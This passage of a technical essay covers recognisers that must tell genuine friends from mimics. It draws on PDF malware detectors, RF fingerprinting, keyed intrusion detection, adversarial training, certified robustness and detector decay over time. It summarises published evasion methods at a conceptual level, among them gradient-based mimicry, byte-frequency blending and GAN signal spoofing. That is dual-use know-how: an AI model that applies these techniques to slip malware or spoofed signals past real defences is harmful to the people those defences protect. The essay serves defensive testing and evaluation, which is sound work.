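A version of SL2013 that used only the eight conserved features stopped all of these disguises but classified ordinary files poorly. At a threshold that rejected 4% of harmless files, it accepted 11% of undisguised malware. Step 4 of the procedure therefore can't always mean discarding the other signals.

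What worked better was to keep all the signals and use the conserved ones to make practice attacks more realistic. The training program takes a malicious file with signals m and searches for altered signals x that make this sum as small as possible:

f(x) + λ × Σ (xᵢ − mᵢ)², with xᵢ = mᵢ for every conserved signal i

Here f(x) is the current rule's maliciousness score for x, and λ sets the penalty for each change. The program adds the altered examples to the training data as malicious, retrains the rule, and repeats. Without the condition on conserved signals, the search can remove the script that does the harm, so the program may train the rule on harmless "attacks".

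| Disguises stopped, of 100 | Original | Retrained on EvadeML's own disguises | Practice attacks may change any signal | Practice attacks leave conserved signals alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 96 | 62 | 87 |
| Hidost | 2 | 98 | 70 | 100 |
| PDFRate, values | 2 | 96 | 100 | not defined |
| PDFRate, yes or no | 100 | not needed | 100 | 100 |

The condition also reduced the damage to ordinary accuracy. Hidost retrained without it missed noticeably more malware whenever fewer than 1% of harmless files could be refused. Hidost retrained with it still lost some accuracy at the strictest settings, but it scored a random malicious file as more suspicious than a random harmless one about 99.8% of the time. An expert's guess about which signals matter was less dependable than the sandbox. Fixing only the JavaScript signals stopped all 100 disguises for SL2013 but only 53 for Hidost.

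Judging by EvadeML alone, one would simply retrain on EvadeML. Tong and colleagues tried five more attacks, and those gave a different answer.

- Mimicry copies the properties of harmless files into a malicious one, and a stronger version, Mimicry+, picks the most harmless-looking files to copy. Mimicry+ got past most of the defences of the value-based PDFRate that had trained on EvadeML, but not past the versions that had trained on altered signals.
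- MalGAN uses a neural network to decide which harmless signals to add. It beat recognisers that had trained on EvadeML every time in most cases, and never beat those that had trained with conserved features.
- Reverse mimicry starts from a harmless file and plants a malicious script in it, in a part of the tree that SL2013 and Hidost do not examine. This fooled the rules that used only conserved features in a substantial share of cases. For Hidost, the rule that kept all its signals did nearly 20 percentage points better.
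- A custom attack rewrote words such as "JavaScript" in a numeric code that PDF readers understand and the PDFRate software did not. It defeated the conserved-only rule completely, yet the rule that combined all signals with conserved-feature training still stopped 98%.

In the last two attacks, the malicious file still needed its script but could easily avoid the recogniser's measurement of it. A designer who has found something a foe cannot do without should therefore also ask what other forms it could take. The method is also narrower than these results may suggest, since it covers only yes-or-no signals and one file format. It relies on deleting parts of a file one at a time and confirming in a sandbox whether the file still works, which nobody can do with an enemy bomber.

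### Radio fingerprints

A signal can also be hard to copy because friends have something that foes cannot obtain. Radio engineers long believed they had found such a signal in the transmitter. Every transmitter contains analogue parts, such as oscillators, mixers and amplifiers, and no two are made exactly alike. One oscillator runs a little fast, and one amplifier distorts strong signals a little more than another. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* that these imperfections slightly alter the waveform without disturbing communication, and that a neural network can learn to identify the device from the alterations.

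Military engineers began to identify radars by their RF fingerprints about thirty years ago, and the technique can separate devices of the same make and model. According to *Improved RF Fingerprint-based Identity Verification*, by Reising, Tyler and colleagues, most researchers have assumed that a fingerprint is fixed and difficult to mimic. Reising's team tested that assumption with equipment that anyone can buy.

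The friendly devices were eight TP-Link Wi-Fi adapters. The researchers recorded 1,000 transmissions from each with a spectrum analyser eight feet away and examined only the preamble, a standard 16-microsecond opening sequence that is meant to be the same for every device. The signal-to-noise ratio was 9 decibels, so the signal was about eight times as strong as the noise. Fingerprinting usually works poorly at that level. The researchers used a separate rule for each adapter to decide whether a transmission really came from it.

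The attacker recorded four seconds of a friend's traffic and transmitted with either a $4,000 programmable radio or a $470 one, though it needed two of the cheaper radios to receive its own transmissions. It could replay the recording, pass its own signal through an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce the friend's signals), or use a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network alters the signal, another detects the alteration, and the two are trained against each other. With eight friends, three methods and two radios, there were 48 attacks. The researchers counted an attack as defeated if the rule accepted no more than 10% of its transmissions.

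| Version of the recogniser | Successful attacks, $4,000 radio | Successful attacks, $470 radio | Highest false acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before improvement | 5 of 24 | 1 of 24 | about 35% |
| With matched filtering | 0 of 24 | 3 of 24 | 47.2% |
| With the "most informative" parts of the signal | 7 of 24 | 5 of 24 | 83.4% |

Matched filtering compares each received symbol with its known ideal shape, which raises the signal above the noise. It cut the number of successful attacks from six to three, while the rules still accepted at least 94% of each friend's transmissions. But the three remaining attacks all copied the same adapter, and for that adapter the highest acceptance rate with the cheap radio rose from 14.5% to 47.2%. Since a mimic can choose whom to copy, the defender should judge the filter by how well it protects the most easily copied friend, as well as by the total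 number of successful attacks.

The bottom row shows the result of choosing signals without considering how hard they are to copy. Reising and colleagues selected the parts of the signal with the highest entropy, a statistical measure of how much information they carry, and twice as many attacks succeeded. They also tried adding another radio of the same model as the attacker's to the training data. This stopped all attacks by the cheaper radio but not all those by the more expensive one, and a defender rarely knows which model the attacker will use.

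Earlier mimics had done better under easier conditions. Reising and colleagues describe one that succeeded at least 90% of the time at 15 decibels and above, but its attacker and friends all used the same model of programmable radio, so the attacker had less to imitate. Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Network for Wireless Signal Spoofing*, simulated an attacker with a transmitter and a receiver. The receiver classified each attempt and sent the result back to the transmitter, so the pair formed a GAN over the air. The defender accepted 7.9% of random signals, 36.2% of replayed signals and 76.2% of the GAN's signals.

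The simulated fingerprint was much simpler than a real one, consisting of a single shift in the timing of the wave and the effects of the path between transmitter and receiver. The attacker's receiver also stood almost beside the defender's. A later version, *Generative Adversarial Network in the Air* (Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu, 2020), reports that the GAN still outperformed the other attacks when that receiver was far away. Four transmitting antennas raised the GAN's success rate to 100%, while extra antennas on the defender's side lowered it.

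In 2025, Ma and colleagues experimented with ten real transmitters for LoRa, a low-power radio standard for sensors and meters. An attacker with full knowledge of the recogniser made it attribute 98.9% of packets to a chosen device by adding interference about a third as strong as the signal. Interference a thousandth as strong as the signal achieved this for 21.3% of packets. An attacker with almost no prior knowledge, who practised on other devices and a different network, caused errors in 81.7% of packets. That percentage counts any wrong device as a success, so it doesn't measure how often a mimic passes as a particular friend. The researchers added the interference to the recogniser's input on a computer instead of transmitting it, so both results are a worst case.

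One defence is to include such interference in the training data. Sagduyu and Erpek (2024), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense for LoRa Device Identification and Authentication*, report that this made their attacks ineffective and only slightly reduced accuracy on clean signals. However, their attacks used a one-step method, and Ma and colleagues found a repeated version of that method more powerful.

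Copying a radio fingerprint therefore costs money. In Reising and colleagues' experiment, it took two cheap radios costing under $1,000 in total, a few seconds of listening, and some standard software. Most of the copies still failed, so a fingerprint is worth checking, but a match alone is not enough reason to admit a bomber.

### Rules with a secret

A defender can hide which signals it checks instead of finding signals that are hard to copy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defender can check only three of ten signals on each arrival and a foe can copy only five. A foe that knows which three will be checked can copy them and always pass, but if it has to guess, the chance that its five include all three is 10 in 120, or about 8%.

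If the defender always checks the same three signals, the foe can discover them by trial and error. Choosing three at random for each arrival prevents this, but with 30 tries the foe still has a 93% chance of getting in at least once. A foe that copies all ten signals perfectly passes every time, because randomising cannot beat the limit set by the total variation distance between friendly and copied signals. A defender able to check all ten would stop the foe that copies only five, with no need for secrecy.

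*KIDS* (Mrdovic and Drazenovic, 2010) applies the idea to network intrusion detection. Its keyed detector splits the contents of a data packet into words and learns which words, and which transitions between them, are normal. The secret key is the set of characters at which it splits, so a mimic without the key does not know which words to imitate. For example, if the key is "=" and "&", the text "user=anna&id=7" becomes "user", "anna", "id" and "7". If the key is "a" and "d", the same text becomes "user=", "nn", "&i" and "=7".

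An attacker who could send probes and see how the detector responded could recover the key very easily. In a simplified version of the attack, the attacker joins two words that the detector classifies as normal with some character. If the character belongs to the key, the detector finds two familiar words. Otherwise it finds one unfamiliar word. Repeating the pair many times makes the difference large enough to affect the score. A byte has 256 possible values, so there are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, far too many to guess. But an attacker who can test one character at a time needs only about 256 probes. A sound cipher does not let an attacker check a key piece by piece.

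Anagram, a detector that models short sequences of bytes, had a similar weakness. Its designers added a secret mask that affects how it processes each packet. *Randomized anagram revisited* describes how an attacker can recover the mask after a short period of interaction, and finds that evasion is then easier than it would be without randomisation. It also proposes a simple countermeasure to the recovery attack.

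The general objection to secret rules is Kerckhoffs's principle, which Mrdovic and Perunicic (2008) applied to network intrusion in *Kerckhoffs' Principle for Intrusion Detection*. The keyed detector formally satisfies the principle, because its method is public and only the key is secret. But a key protects a system only if opponents can't learn it by watching the system work, and if the defender can replace it faster than opponents recover it. Also, because only the defender holds this key, friends can't use it to prove that they are friends, as they could if each held a secret key.

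A designer can account for the objection by measuring the error rates twice, once with the key hidden and once with it disclosed. The difference is the benefit of secrecy, which lasts for about as many queries as an opponent needs to recover the key. If opponents can probe freely, the designer should plan on the error rates measured with the key disclosed.

### Several signals at once

Combining signals helps most when a mimic that copies one well is no more likely to copy the others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a recogniser makes three checks, each of which accepts 99% of friends and 30% of mimics, and admits only those that pass all three. If the results are independent, it admits 97% of friends and 2.7% of mimics. If the same mimics pass every check, it still admits 30% of mimics, so the extra checks stop no more of them and may turn away more friends.

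When the opponent copies each signal well, each added signal helps only a little, even if the signals are independent. If three independent signals each have a total variation distance of 0.1 between friends and mimics, the distance for all three together is at most 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. Any rule that uses these signals and accepts 99% of friends must therefore also accept at least about 72% of mimics.

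Many recognisers add up weighted evidence, so a foe can make up for one bad mark with many good ones that are easy to copy, as the spammers did when they padded messages with innocent words. A rule can prevent this by requiring a pass on a signal that is hard to copy, whatever the rest of the score. But it will then also reject a friend with a faulty transmitter, even if all its other signals are right.

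Signals that look independent in the training data may still be easy to copy together. An oscillator's error is a poor predictor of an amplifier's, but a replayed recording contains traces of both. In reverse mimicry, a malicious script placed inside a genuine harmless file similarly inherits thousands of friendly signals at once. The designer should therefore estimate the effort needed for each method of attack, as well as for copying each signal. If copying three signals separately takes 200, 300 and 400 units of effort, but stealing a friendly radio that supplies all three takes 250, an attacker needs only 250 units to copy all three, not 900.

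A second classifier may add little protection if it reads the same signal as the first. Sagduyu and Erpek trained one network to tell which of two LoRa devices was transmitting, and another to tell genuine devices from impostors. Interference designed against one network could be much less effective against the other, but a single pattern designed against both fooled both. The two networks read the same samples of the radio wave, so an attacker who controlled the wave controlled the input to both.

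The same experiment also shows that a single summary figure can be misleading when judging a copy. The impostors' signals scored 0.0096 on a measure of difference that runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Yet a network correctly distinguished genuine signals from imitations 97.55% of the time on balanced data, which requires a total variation distance of about 0.95. Distributions that far apart could not score 0.0096, so the measure must have covered less than the network received, probably single readings instead of whole sequences of 32.

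A second signal is most useful when faking it requires something that the first disguise did not include. A recording of a friendly radio reproduces much of the friend's hardware fingerprint, but the replayed signal comes from the attacker's location. If receivers at several sites compared the signal's direction, the attacker would also have to transmit from the right place, however good the recording was.

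## Testing a recogniser with mimics and training it on them

Once the signals and threshold are chosen, the designer has to make mimics, or have somebody else make them, and count how many the recogniser accepts. Held-out examples aren't enough, because most of the foes among them weren't trying to get past this particular recogniser. Computer security researchers have run such tests since the early 2000s and have found that they can easily make a recogniser seem safer than it is.

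### An intrusion made of normal steps

A program opens files and sends data through system calls, which are requests to the operating system. An intrusion detector named pH recorded every sequence of six consecutive system calls that a program made in normal use. It treated any other sequence of six as suspicious, since an intruder who had taken control of the program would presumably make calls in an unusual order. As suspicious sequences accumulated, pH slowed the program down.

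Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, worked out when an intruder could avoid this. Let A be the set of call sequences that the detector accepts without an alarm, and M the set of sequences that do the harm the intruder wants. Mimicry is possible if and only if the two sets overlap:

A ∩ M ≠ ∅

M is larger than it looks, because almost any system call can be made in a way that achieves nothing, such as trying to open a file that doesn't exist. The detector ignored whether calls succeeded, so an intruder could place useless calls between the useful ones until every run of six calls looked normal. Wagner and Soto described both sets as finite-state machines, so a program could check for an overlap in less than a second.

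The researchers trained pH on two days of downloads from a file server and picked a published attack on that server more or less at random. pH detected the original attack. The search program found no version that pH would accept, because three of the attack's calls never occurred in normal use. But an intruder could do similar harm without those three calls, and after a few hours with the program the researchers had a sequence of eight useful calls among more than a hundred useless ones. The sequence contained no suspicious runs, so no threshold on their number would have stopped it.

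Wagner and Soto say themselves that their evidence is thin. They tried one attack on one server program with one detector, and they compared the attack's sequence of calls with the record of normal calls instead of running it against a protected machine. They conclude that the risk exists but that its size is unknown. Their idea of testing against everything an attacker could do, not only the attacks already seen, has lasted.

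### Copying byte frequencies

*Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, 2006) applied the idea to network traffic. The target, PAYL, learns how often each byte value occurs in normal packets of a given length. It scores a new packet by adding up the differences from those frequencies, each divided by how much that byte's frequency normally varies.

Attackers already had tools that rewrote malicious code so that no two copies looked alike, which concealed the code but did not make it look friendly. CLET, the tool closest to mimicry, also padded the code with common bytes. The recogniser PAYL could still detect every copy CLET produced, so a designer who stopped testing there would have reported a perfect detection rate.

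Fogla and colleagues collected about 15 days of web traffic to their department. They trained PAYL on 14 days and gave the last day to the attacker. The attacker replaced the malicious program's most frequent bytes with those of normal traffic, then filled the remaining space with bytes that evened out the differences in frequency. The attacker could learn the normal frequencies from between 8 and 40 packets.

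With the threshold set so that PAYL flagged one normal packet in 10,000, the attack passed in a single packet of 1,460 bytes. With a threshold so strict that PAYL flagged one normal packet in ten, the attacker had to split the attack, but it still passed as five packets of 730 bytes. A version of PAYL that counted pairs of neighbouring bytes was only marginally better, because it gave higher scores to both attacks and normal packets, so its threshold had to rise as well.

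### Mimicry as part of the attacker's objective

Both of these attacks were built around a particular detector. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first published in 2013, gave a general method for any recogniser whose score changes smoothly with the signals. Their score g(x) measures hostility, so the recogniser accepts x as a friend when g(x) is below zero. The attacker starts from a hostile example x⁰ and looks for the altered version x that makes F(x) as small as possible:

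F(x) = ĝ(x) − (λ/n) × Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

- ĝ(x) is the attacker's estimate of the hostility score. An attacker who knows the rule uses the real score, and one who doesn't trains a substitute.
- x₁ to xₙ are friendly examples that the attacker has collected.
- k is a function that is largest when x coincides with a friendly example and shrinks as the two move apart, and h sets how quickly it shrinks. The sum is therefore large where friends are plentiful.
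- λ sets how much the attacker values resemblance to friends compared with a low score. At λ = 0 the attacker ignores resemblance.
- d(x, x⁰) is the amount of change from the original, and d_max is the most the attacker can manage.

A computer searches by gradient descent, which means repeatedly making the small change that lowers F fastest.

The extra term is useful to an attacker because a trained rule's scores are dependable only where it had training examples. A search that follows the hostility score alone can end up in a region that neither friends nor foes occupy, where the attacker can't be confident that the estimated score matches the real recogniser's. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, Biggio and colleagues altered a 3 until a recogniser classified it as a 7. The result hardly resembled a 7 without the extra term, but looked like a blend of the two digits with it.

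They then tested the method on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, with the counts of about 100 keywords as signals. Removing a keyword may break a PDF, but adding one is easy, so they allowed only additions, up to 50 per file. They set each recogniser's threshold to reject 0.5% of harmless files and recorded how false acceptance rose with the number of additions. A linear rule accepted almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. Attackers who didn't know the rule, and trained a substitute on 100 files labelled by the target, did only slightly worse than attackers who knew everything.

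Neural networks appeared much safer at first. For most malicious files, the network's score barely responded to small changes, so the search had no direction to follow and stopped almost at once. Adding the mimicry term directed the search towards the friendly files, and many more attacks then succeeded. The networks had passed the earlier test because the search got stuck, so that result did not show how well they could tell a mimic from a friend. Against the linear rule, the extra term slowed the attack because it made the search less direct. A tester therefore has to try the attack both with and without the mimicry term.

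### Mimics against a working service

PDFRate, one of the detectors that Tong and colleagues later studied, was a public website that scored any PDF file. Šrndić and Laskov attacked it in their 2014 paper, *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*. Its designers had publicly described 135 of its 202 signals. The researchers could set 35 of these freely and increase another 33 by adding content that PDFRate counted but PDF readers skipped. This left the malicious part of each file unchanged, but they still sent every file to a separate analysis service before and after the change to confirm that it remained malicious.

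Two attacks on PDFRate used 100 malicious files from its training data, nearly all of which it scored as 100% malicious. In the first, the attackers copied as many signals as possible from a harmless file. They tried 30 harmless files for each malicious one, compared the results on their own recogniser, and submitted only the best. The second attack used the method of Biggio and colleagues.

An attacker who knew only which signals PDFRate used lowered its median score to about 42% by copying and 34% by gradient descent. An attacker who also knew the training data and the type of rule lowered it to 28% by copying. So keeping the data and the type of rule secret would have given PDFRate only modest protection once its signals were public.

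PDFRate's designers had foreseen mimicry and tested a defence against it. They imagined an attacker who gives the six most informative signals random values typical of harmless files, and they added some examples altered this way to the malicious training data. The retrained rule resisted that attack very well. Šrndić and Laskov found two flaws in the test.

- The attack barely worked on real files, even against the original rule. The designers had altered numbers in a table, but in a real PDF the signals depend on one another. Lengthening the author's name, for example, makes the file larger and shifts the relative position of everything in it.
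- The defence did not carry over to another attack. Against the copying attack, the retrained rule detected fewer than 10% of the mimics. Retraining on examples of the copying attack restored its resistance to that attack.

Tong and colleagues later saw the same pattern when recognisers trained on one program's disguises failed against another's. Attackers' methods also change, which adds to the problem. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a review of attacks with PDF files, describes how researchers first used rules of thumb to make malicious files resemble harmless ones, then used computers to search for the best disguise, which proved more effective. A good result against one generation of mimics was accurate when published but had little bearing on the next generation.

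### Running the test

These failures suggest a procedure.

1. Set the threshold using friends alone, at a false rejection rate that the defender can live with, and keep it there. Otherwise a developer can make false acceptance look better by quietly rejecting more friends.
2. Measure how many unchanged foes the recogniser accepts at that threshold, as a baseline.
3. Have testers turn foes into mimics, and check that each mimic can still do what the foe came to do. A sandbox can check a program. For an aircraft, an engineer may have to judge whether the altered machine would still fly its mission. Leave any mimic that no longer works out of the count.
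4. Repeat the test with attackers who have only observed friends, attackers who also know the signals, and attackers who also know the rule. The differences show how much of the protection depends on secrecy.
5. Make the test adaptive, meaning that the attackers know the defence and design their attacks against it. If an attack fails, find out why. A search that got stuck calls for a different search.
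6. Report false acceptance separately for each attack, each level of knowledge and each type of friend copied, along with the number of trials.

If the developers retrain the recogniser on some of the mimics, they should leave out all the mimics made by at least one method. The table shows what a report might then contain. The recogniser rejects 0.5% of friends throughout.

| Invented example: mimics accepted | Method used in retraining | Method kept out of retraining |
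|---|---|---|
| Attacker has observed friends | 1% | 18% |
| Attacker also knows the signals | 2% | 46% |
| Attacker also knows the rule | 4% | 81% |

The six figures average about 25%, but that average doesn't describe any particular attacker. An opponent who can learn the rule and choose the method gets in 81% of the time, and that is the figure to plan on. It applies to the day of the test, since test mimics become outdated as opponents learn new methods.

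Step 5 is the hardest to carry out honestly, because the testers must try to defeat a system that they or their colleagues built. It is also hard to know when to stop. One successful attack shows that a recogniser is weak, but a failed attack may only mean that the tester lacked skill or time. A partial remedy is to have outsiders do the testing, with the same access as the developers and some reward for succeeding.

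### When no mimic gets in

Suppose that testers send 500 mimics and the recogniser rejects all of them. The true false acceptance rate may still be above zero, because a recogniser that accepts one mimic in a thousand would usually pass this test. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no acceptance in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit with 95% confidence is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

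(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.6%

For large n, the limit is close to 3/n. A hundred trials with no acceptances therefore give a limit of about 3%, and a defender needs about 3,000 to show a rate below 0.1%. A single acceptance in 500 trials raises the limit to about 0.9%.

Even at 0.6%, a foe with 30 independent tries has about a 16% chance of getting in.

The trials must also be independent. If testers make 50 variants each of ten hostile programs, and all variants of a program tend to succeed or fail together, the effective number of trials is closer to 10 than 500. Ten trials in which no hostile program succeeds give an upper limit of about 26% on the success rate. The same problem arises with 500 radio transmissions from one imitation transmitter.

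The most important restriction is that the limit applies only to mimics that the same maker produces in the same way. The 500 trials sample one method, and no statistical formula extends the result to another. When PDFRate's designers retrained it, thousands of trials of their own simulated attack without a false acceptance would have given a very low limit, yet PDFRate would still have accepted more than 90% of the files that Šrndić and Laskov made by copying. A foe who rehearses on a substitute also submits only its best attempt, as Šrndić and Laskov did with their 30 candidates, so a tester who submits mimics at random would understate what such a foe can achieve.

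### Training against the worst case

Once testers have a method for making mimics, developers can use it during training as well. Adversarial training does this systematically. Instead of looking for the rule with the smallest average loss on the training examples, it looks for the rule with the smallest average loss after an attacker has changed each example in the most damaging way allowed:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

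Here θ stands for the weights of the rule, x for an example and y for its correct label. L is the loss, δ is a change to the example, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's move and the minimum outside is the defender's. In practice, the training program alternates between the two moves. For each batch of examples, it searches for a damaging change to each one, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed examples.

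The formula assumes that whatever hurts the defender helps the attacker equally. Biggio and colleagues point out that real interests are not exactly opposed, since a spammer wants a message to appeal to readers as well as get past the filter. Adversarial training may therefore reduce accuracy to stop attacks that no real opponent would use.

More seriously, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large neural network. The program uses the worst change its search finds, and a better search may find a worse one. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of robust neural networks, concludes that adversarial training can't guarantee any level of robustness, and that developers can only measure robustness with known attacks. A developer who has trained a rule this way still has to run the adaptive test.

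Most of the measurements come from image recognition, where researchers usually allow only small changes to an image. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinarily trained ones. The models date from 2018 to 2024 and come from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests each model with the same four attacks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

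| Images and largest change allowed | Accuracy on unchanged images | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost on unchanged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each pixel value by 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, overall distance of 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, each pixel value by 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, each pixel value by 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

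The figures are averages over the models in each group. The last column compares each model with an ordinary one of the same design or, in about half the cases, a similar design, because nobody had published a figure for the same one. The losses are therefore approximate.

The most robust model in the first row was right on 93.6% of unchanged images and 75.28% of attacked ones. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. The best ordinary model is right on 99.5% of unchanged images, 5.9 percentage points more than the robust model.

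A friend-or-foe recogniser may lose less accuracy than this. The attacker in the image tests can change pictures of every class, but only foes have a reason to become mimics. A developer can therefore apply the inner maximum only to the foes and leave the friends unchanged, as Tong and colleagues did when they trained their PDF detectors. Any loss of accuracy will then tend to affect the friends who look most like disguised foes, and the false rejection rate should show whether the loss is tolerable.

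### Guarantees within a radius

Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a proof. A certificate for an input x guarantees that no change smaller than some radius ε can alter the recogniser's decision about x. Unlike a test result, it holds against attacks nobody has thought of yet, as long as they stay within the radius.

One way to get such a proof is to limit how fast the score can change. Suppose that altering the signals by a distance r never changes the score by more than K × r. The number K is a Lipschitz constant. If a foe's score is a margin m below the threshold, the foe must then move at least a distance of m/K to be accepted:

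certified radius = m / K

In a made-up example, a foe scores 0.6 below the threshold of a rule with K = 2. Its certified radius is 0.3, so no disguise within that distance will make the rule accept it as a friend.

Multiplying the constants of a neural network's layers gives a valid K for the whole network. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) explain in *LipNeXt* that this product can be far larger than necessary, which makes the certified radius tiny. Researchers therefore build networks from layers that never stretch distances, so that K is 1. Earlier networks of this type mostly had no more than 32 million weights and performed poorly on large image collections. Hu and colleagues trained networks with one to two billion weights. They report that the share of ImageNet pictures classified correctly with a certified radius of 1 rose by up to 8% over the earlier networks.

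Another way is randomised smoothing, which works with almost any existing recogniser. The system adds random noise to the input many times, runs the recogniser on each noisy copy, and takes the majority verdict. A small change to the input can shift the votes only slightly, so a larger majority certifies a larger radius. The system estimates the majority from a sample, so it can be wrong, with a small probability that the designer chooses. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) identifies these two methods as the current leaders when the limit is on the straight-line distance between inputs.

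Certified accuracy falls quickly as the radius grows. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that the strongest of several earlier methods certified 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5 but only 29.2% at a radius of 3. The radius here limits the sum of the changes to all pixel values. The paper's own method does better than standard smoothing and is nearly ten times as fast. Even a radius of 3 is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker uses all of it by changing three of the 3,072 values in an image from one extreme to the other.

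### Small changes and wholesale copies

Research on images concentrates on small changes because an attacker who could change a picture of a cat without limit could replace it with a picture of a dog, and "dog" would then be the right answer. But a mimic's correct label doesn't change with its appearance. A hostile aircraft that looks exactly like an airliner is still hostile, so the defender can't ignore large changes.

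No certificate can cover every mimic. Suppose the rule accepts a certain friend, and a foe's signals lie at a distance D from that friend's. The certified radius for the foe must be less than D, because a foe that changes its signals by D can match the friend's exactly, and the rule will accept it. This limit is lower for foes whose signals are already close to a friend's.

A certificate for a friend can help a mimic, because it guarantees that the rule will accept anything within a certain distance of that friend, whoever sends it. This is useful when the friend has a noisy transmitter or a dirty windscreen, but it also means that a mimic doesn't need to copy the friend exactly. Designers who want to stop mimics should therefore be careful about requiring large certified radii for friends.

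The mathematical distance may also have little to do with how hard a change is for the foe to make. Repainting an aircraft takes a day and changes thousands of pixels in a photograph. Slightly altering the rhythm of its engine echo changes only a few numbers but may require a different engine. A certificate that covers only signal changes up to a certain total size would therefore cover the altered echo but not the new paint, which is the easier disguise.

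For adversarial training, a developer can instead choose a set Δ that contains the disguises a foe could practically use, however large the changes. Tong and colleagues took a step toward this by using practice attacks that left only the conserved signals unchanged. This works to the extent that the disguises still differ from friends, since no training can separate perfect copies from the friends they imitate.

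## Watching a deployed recogniser for decay and for mimics

A test with mimics measures a recogniser's error rates only on the day of the test. Once the recogniser is in service, both error rates change as friends buy new equipment and foes change their methods. A defender therefore needs a forecast of how fast the recogniser will decay and a way to notice when it has begun to accept mimics as friends.

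### Forecasting the decay

The simplest forecast comes from an archive of dated examples. The developer trains the recogniser on the oldest ones and tests it on each later month in turn. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argue that research on Android malware commonly failed to do this properly and so reported inflated results. They set three rules for a realistic test:

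1. Every training example is older than every test example.
2. Within each test period, friends and foes come from the same dates.
3. The share of foes in the test data matches their share in use, which the researchers put at about 10% for Android programs.

They applied the rules to two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 programs from 2014 to 2016. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. F1 = 2S / (2S + R + A), where S is the number of foes stopped, R the number of false rejections and A the number of false acceptances.

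| How the researchers divided the data | DREBIN, 10% malware | MaMaDroid, 10% malware | DREBIN, 90% malware | MaMaDroid, 90% malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Testing on older programs | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Friends and foes from different dates | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| By all the rules on timing | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so randomly splitting the data into training and test sets usually puts a relative of each malicious test program in the training set. After deployment, the detector encounters new families that were not in its training data. If the friendly and hostile programs in the data date from different periods, the detector can learn to tell old programs from new ones, for instance by checking whether they call a recently added operating system function.

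The decay barely shows in the two right-hand columns, where malware makes up 90% of both training and test data. This is partly because F1 rises with the share of foes, even when the error rates stay the same. For example, suppose a recogniser stops 60% of foes and rejects 5% of friends. If 10% of 1,000 arrivals are foes, it stops 60 foes, accepts 40 and rejects 45 friends, so its F1 is 0.59. If 90% are foes, its F1 is 0.75.

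The third rule needs regular attention because the share of malware changes. In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) report that malware made up 16.3% of a large public archive of Android programs in 2023, while older industry estimates ranged from 6% to 10%. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) warns that the 10% figure may be out of date. Timing errors also persist, and *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists temporal bias as one of two biases that invalidate a large fraction of published detection results.

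To compare detectors that decay at different speeds, Pendlebury and colleagues proposed a single figure, the area under time (AUT). For scores f₁ to f_N in N successive periods, it is the average height of the line that joins them:

AUT = [ (f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (f_{N−1} + f_N)/2 ] / (N − 1)

Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 give an area of (0.85 + 0.70 + 0.55) / 3 = 0.70. A detector that scored a steady 0.7 would have the same area but would be much better at the end of the test, scoring 0.7 rather than 0.5. Anyone who reports the area should therefore also report the last score, and can calculate both for false acceptance alone.

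Over 24 months, DREBIN had an area of 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32, and a neural network that used DREBIN's signals 0.64. MaMaDroid would have come first based on the best scores in the original papers. DREBIN did better than the neural network for the first few months, so the right choice depends on how soon the defender can replace the rule.

### How fast recognisers have decayed

Longer records now exist. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected just over a million Android programs from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015. They trained four kinds of classifier on programs from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on later ones. The best of the four in the first test gave these results:

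| Test period | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out months of 2013 and 2014 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The last two rows are averages over years that differed widely. The right-hand column should worry a defender most. Only friends who are turned away complain, so a defender who relied on complaints would have thought this recogniser was improving while it let in more than half the malware.

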